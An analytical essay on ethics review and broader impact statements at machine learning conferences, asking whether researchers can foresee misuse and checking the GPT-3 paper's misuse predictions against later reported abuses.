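To learn why so few authors changed their research, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. The research appeared to change in 11 papers and did not change in eight. In the other six, the authors had already been following the practice in question, so an unchanged method isn't always a failure. Because the researchers deliberately chose the papers for variety, the sample can't show how common such cases are.

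At ICLR, authors can reply to reviewers before the decision, and reviewers can then raise their scores. The team found that authors often used these replies to answer ethical criticism at length and partly concede the point, but left the concessions out of the version they submitted elsewhere. They do not report how many of the 25 histories followed this pattern. In their view, authors had a reason to please the reviewers before the decision but not afterwards, because the next conference would assign new reviewers, who might not notice the problem.

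The explanation is plausible and fits the NeurIPS evidence. In 2021 the program chairs set ethical conditions on eight papers and eventually accepted all of them. Authors were less attentive when less depended on their response. Bengio and colleagues counted author responses to only 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%). In Liu and colleagues' sample, which left out most of the rejected papers, the rate was 58%.

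Authors who wanted their papers accepted next time may also have had good reason to address the technical objections before the ethical ones. In most of the 25 cases, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical problem, and the others discussed technical matters. In one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5.

The team invited 25 authors to an interview and three accepted. One described revisions that were mostly extra tables and metrics, and said that reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third called review an editorial process. This author had cut a criticised part of the paper but had also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, which is substantial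 new research. Three interviews can illustrate how authors think about reviews, but the main finding has to rest on the comparison of papers.

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose requiring authors to disclose earlier ethics flags, in confidence, when they resubmit a paper. Authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to review the issue, without showing the ordinary reviewers the earlier reviews or scores. This would restore some of the pressure on authors that disappears after a rejection. It would also carry unfounded flags from one conference to the next, so authors would need the right to dispute them. Conferences would also need a way to detect authors who didn't disclose earlier flags.

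The team also suggests an early ethics review that authors would have to complete before they could submit a full paper. There is some evidence for reviewing early. *ESR* (2021) describes an Ethics and Society Review in which researchers had to complete a review of their project's risks and mitigations before a funding programme released their money. The panel reviewed 35 small grants. Of the researchers who responded to a later survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all wanted to keep the process. These are the researchers' own reports, and nobody compared their plans with those of a group that had skipped the review. But the panel could suggest changes before the funded work began, whereas a conference reviewer usually reads about experiments that are already finished.

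## Whether researchers can foresee the misuse of their own work

An early ethics review can help only if researchers or their reviewers can tell what might go wrong. Misuse, the deliberate use of a research result to cause harm, is especially hard to predict because it depends on the plans of people the researchers will probably never meet.

### Lessons from older forms of review

Prunkl and colleagues finished their analysis in February 2021, before either of the two large studies of the 2020 statements had appeared, so they compared the NeurIPS rule with older ways of making researchers think about harm.

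| Form of review | Research covered | Impacts considered | Good or bad | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | All but very theoretical work | On society | Both | Late |
| Ethics boards | Studies of people | From the research process | Both | Early |
| Some other computing conferences | Varies | From the research process | Both | Late |
| Research funders | All | On society | Mainly good | Early |

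Funders ask about effects on society as a whole, but they use terms like "public benefit" on their forms, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. NeurIPS did ask about harm to society, but only after the research was finished. Such harm is harder to predict than harm to a study's participants.

Prunkl and colleagues describe a trial, reported by Owen and Goldberg, in which a British research council required nanoscience researchers applying for funding to submit a risk register, a list of possible environmental, health and societal impacts and any ethical concerns. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future impacts on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who considered larger impacts had brought specialists from other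 disciplines into their projects.

The trial suggests that asking earlier isn't enough. But the applicants were competing for money, so some may have thought of a harm and left it out.

Prunkl and colleagues still saw possible benefits in the NeurIPS rule. Authors know the limits of their own methods, so they might notice a risk before anyone else. Regulators, who usually lag behind new technology, would then have more time to respond, and other researchers could work on defences. Reading many statements together might also show where researchers agreed or disagreed about a danger.

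They also listed ways the rule could do harm. Statements might be vague or misleading. Researchers might come to think that a paragraph is enough to deal with a technology's social consequences, which would trivialise the work of specialists who study them. Authors might also resent the task and turn against ethics in general. For misuse, the most serious of these worries is a false sense of security, because a reader who sees that the authors foresee no harmful applications can't tell whether they looked for any.

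### Too little knowledge, too many uses

Nanayakkara and colleagues use the phrase "speculative fiction" when citing a criticism that Eytan Adar made in 2018, the year of Hecht's proposal. The phrase describes a real problem, because authors without evidence about future uses can write a plausible story, and reviewers have no better evidence to correct it.

Computer scientists rarely have training in studying social effects, as Prunkl and colleagues point out. But predicting misuse also requires knowing what a method makes possible and how reliably it works, which authors know better than almost anyone. They know much less about who would want to misuse the method and what that person could already do without it.

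It isn't obvious who would foresee misuse better than the researchers themselves. When Ofer (2020) posted *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that machine learning researchers lack the training to analyse societal consequences, and then asked who has it. Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* that researchers in their own field, which specialises in the ethics of AI, often treat their work as inherently beneficial and overlook its possible harms. The field's conferences did not explicitly require impact statements at the time.

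The British trial suggests adding people from other disciplines as a remedy, but computer scientists increasingly write about society without them. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) used a classifier to find sentences about ethical values or social problems in about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. Such sentences made up 20.9% of the text they examined in papers by teams with social scientists or humanities scholars, and 7.8% in papers by computer scientists alone. Yet the share of all such sentences that came from computer scientists alone rose from 49% to 71% over the decade, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 26% to 4%. A sentence about using AI in healthcare also counts, so these figures measure attention to society rather than foresight.

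The inventor of a general-purpose method can't foresee every use of it. A technique for training neural networks faster, for example, could help a hospital or a fraudster. The current NeurIPS checklist, which *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces, therefore tells authors to point out a harmful application only if there is a "direct path" to it. Researchers who improve image generators might mention deepfakes (realistic fake images or video), but those who develop a generic training algorithm needn't mention that it would help people build deepfake generators faster.

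This limit is sensible for a single paper, because readers would learn nothing if every paper on optimisation contained the same warning about deepfakes. But authors can be wrong about which methods are generic. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, give the example of text sentiment classifiers, which researchers first developed for product reviews and others later used to predict things like suicidal intent. That use was unintended and not necessarily misuse, but a fraudster or a government could repurpose a general tool in the same way.

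### Reasons to stay quiet, and bad timing

Even authors who foresee misuse may have reasons not to write about it. Prunkl and colleagues expected authors to focus on risks that are minor or that don't threaten their employer. Companies have further reasons to play down harm, including legal liability.

Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...*, interviewed 25 researchers, nearly all in industry, and found that company cultures favoured speed and innovation over reflection on the societal impact of research. Many of the researchers believed that their work affected society only through their employer's products, but they often didn't know when or how product teams would use it, and they left responsibility for its impact to those teams. A company's paper can therefore omit harms because the researchers don't know how their work will be used, as well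 as out of self-interest. The researchers' belief also overlooks misuse by outsiders, who can misuse a published method even if it never becomes a product.

Hecht argued that openness would gradually change researchers' incentives. He told Quartz that researchers who had to present work with negative impacts "over and over again" would start to make different decisions. This would work only if they described the impacts honestly, and they have less reason to do so the more they stand to lose. Prunkl and colleagues suggested prizes for good statements and ways to reduce the legal and reputational risks of being candid.

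Critics complain that a statement comes too late to change the research. Boyarskaya and colleagues connect this complaint to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in the early 1980s. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can tell what it will do to society, and by the time its effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Hecht wanted a section on harms in funding proposals too, but the British trial shows that such a section may contain little if applicants have no help with it.

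The end of a project is a reasonable time to ask about misuse. Researchers know by then what their method can do, and they still control who gets it. They can do much less after publication. The checklist guidelines suggest steps that are still possible before then, such as limiting access to a model or publishing a defence along with an attack.

### The dispute over policing opinion

Some researchers objected to a conference judging ethics at all. In December 2020 Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, tweeted that it was "alarming" that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews. According to GeekWire, he asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias in the reviews, and since when scientific conferences policed the ethics of technical papers. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture,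 replied that qualitative methods are rigorous and that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they had no skill in them.

The argument soon moved on to the conference's name change and the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, from Google. Domingos's former department publicly criticised him for belittling people and playing down valid concerns about AI ethics. Domingos accused the department of "cowering before the Twitter mob". Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, called it "absolutely essential" to consider the ethical impact of research, but found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks.

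Domingos set out his case at more length in The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020). He found it absurd that a paper on speeding up an algorithm should need a section on "social goods and evils". Learning algorithms, he argued, are mathematical formulas that contain no information about race or gender and can't be biased, although data and data scientists can be. In his view, attempts to remove bias from algorithms add bias in favour of particular groups.

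That argument has little to do with misuse, because a formula can be used to write fraudulent emails even if it contains no information about the victims. His question about the reviewers is better. Chowdhury replied that ethical assessment can generalise, but in the 2021 experiment two sets of committees flagged mostly different papers, so which papers were flagged depended heavily on who read them.

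Prunkl and colleagues describe a similar difficulty at SIGCOMM 2015, a networking conference. Researchers had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge or consent. After long debates, the programme committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The field had not yet agreed on a norm that the committee could apply.

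Political bias is more likely to affect judgments about some harms than others. Hardly anyone defends phishing, but people disagree about what counts as unfair bias, and a tool that one reviewer calls surveillance may be ordinary police work to another. Ethics review led to only a handful of rejections in 2020 and 2021, though researchers may have avoided controversial topics because they expected trouble.

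### The GPT-3 statement in hindsight

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had the longest statement of that year and was unusually specific about misuse. It listed misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win a victim's trust. OpenAI's researchers reasoned that these activities need people who can write well, and that a model could do the writing more cheaply.

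GPT-3's developers also assessed how likely misuse was. They had been watching online forums where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. Forum members had talked about misusing GPT-2, the previous model, after its release in 2019, but the developers had found few experiments since then and no successful deployments. Threat analysts they consulted saw no sign that state-backed groups had changed their operations. The developers concluded that less skilled groups posed no immediate threat, but that much more reliable models could change this. If a bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, a human still has to check its output, which limits the size of the operation. They suspected that researchers would eventually build models consistent enough to attract more malicious users.

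Most of the misuses on the list have since occurred. In June 2025 OpenAI described accounts it had banned for covert influence operations, scams and social engineering. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to get and keep jobs at American technology companies under false identities. Students have handed in essays written by chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Abuse of legal and governmental processes is the least clear case. Courts have received many filings with citations that chatbots invented, but these seem to come mostly from careless lawyers and litigants rather than from deliberate misuse.

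The list of misuses did not include malicious code, even though the authors named code completion among the model's benefits. Their general reasoning about text also covered code. The following year, the survey *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) included help with code for cyberattacks, as well as illegitimate surveillance and censorship.

By 2025 criminals were using models for more than writing code. In August Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about thirty targets and had broken into a few. In both cases the model carried out much of the intrusion itself. The GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", assumed a model that produces text for a human operator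 and did not anticipate this change.

These reports cover only misuse that the companies caught on their own services, so they can't show how common each misuse is or how much of it would have happened without AI. They do show that the GPT-3 paper identified several real misuses and the main obstacle to them, which was unreliability. The paper's predicted timing, "eventually", is too vague to check.

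One good statement is weak evidence about the quality of the other 1,897. OpenAI had been studying the misuse of its models for more than a year. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how it monitored public discussions of GPT-2 for early signs of abuse, and few university groups could do the same. The misuse was also fairly easy to predict, because people were already sending spam and phishing emails, and a machine that writes fluent text is obviously useful for both. The inventor of a new clustering algorithm has no similar existing abuse to reason from.

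Other authors could also borrow the GPT-3 paper's predictions. *IndoNLG* (2021), a paper on generating text in Indonesian, lists misinformation, plagiarism, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and social engineering. The GPT-3 paper has the same list, but with fraudulent essays instead of plagiarism. *IndoNLG* does add its own judgement that the immediate threat was minimal because the use of language models in Indonesia was at an early stage. But a researcher who checked the list against later events would give *IndoNLG* a good score for predictions that came from the GPT-3 paper.

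No published study seems to have systematically compared impact statements with later events. A fair test would have to count correct warnings, false alarms and misuses that no author predicted, and discount correct warnings that were copied. It would also need statements specific enough to be wrong, which are rare.

### Helping authors to look further

Boyarskaya and colleagues blame missed harms on what the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called failures of imagination, or overly simple pictures of the future. They read 35 preprints of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020. Some authors considered harm only in terms of war, government or mass disaster, and some treated any technical advance as a benefit. Others mentioned malicious users or engineering mistakes but ignored the features of their own method that made misuse possible. This last omission matters most for foreseeing misuse,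 because those features are what the authors know best.

The team doubted that a general checklist would help, since it can't account for differences between technologies and may even narrow what authors think about. They recommended that authors start with the people a system might affect, including those who never use it, such as an academic whom students rate on a website. Authors would then ask how much control these people have and what circumstances could lead to harm. This advice is reasonable, but the team did not test whether it helps authors foresee more harms.

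Olteanu and colleagues say that authors should look for harms first and think about mitigation separately, because otherwise they may notice only the problems they know how to fix. This separation seems particularly useful for misuse, which researchers who develop a general method often can't prevent.

Deng and colleagues worked with 25 researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment to develop a template in which authors describe, in order, the intended uses of their work, the people affected, the good and bad impacts, and possible mitigations. Fifteen interns at a large American technology company then spent a week filling in the seventh version for their current projects. They rated how usable it was and whether it had helped them identify harms. The team chose not to analyse the completed templates because that would have revealed unpublished research. The study can therefore show whether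 the interns found the template helpful, but not whether the harms they listed were new, plausible or more numerous than those they would have thought of unaided.

Another way to find gaps is to ask people outside the field. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) compared 1,580 ethics statements from language technology papers of 2022 and 2023 with a survey of 200 people. More than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue, and the most common concerns in the rest included bias, misuse, privacy and misinformation. Survey respondents shared these concerns but more often brought up impersonation, unemployment and the replacement of humans. Some also raised worries that were absent from the statements, such as isolation, over-dependence on AI and the concentration of power. Respondents who worked in the field mostly named concerns that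 the statements already contained.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the authors, who were writing about one paper each, whereas the survey asked about language technology in general and at a later date. The respondents were also volunteers recruited online, mostly aged 20 to 40. Comparing professionals with other users is more informative because both groups answered the same questions. It suggests that people in the field tend to think of the same harms as their colleagues and that outsiders could add others, though nobody has checked whether the additions are better predictions.

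Researchers can act on a foreseen misuse when it is specific enough. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). The findings concerned particular weaknesses, and the companies still controlled who could see them. Most authors who mention misuse in an impact statement, however, describe it in general terms and publish the method in the same paper.
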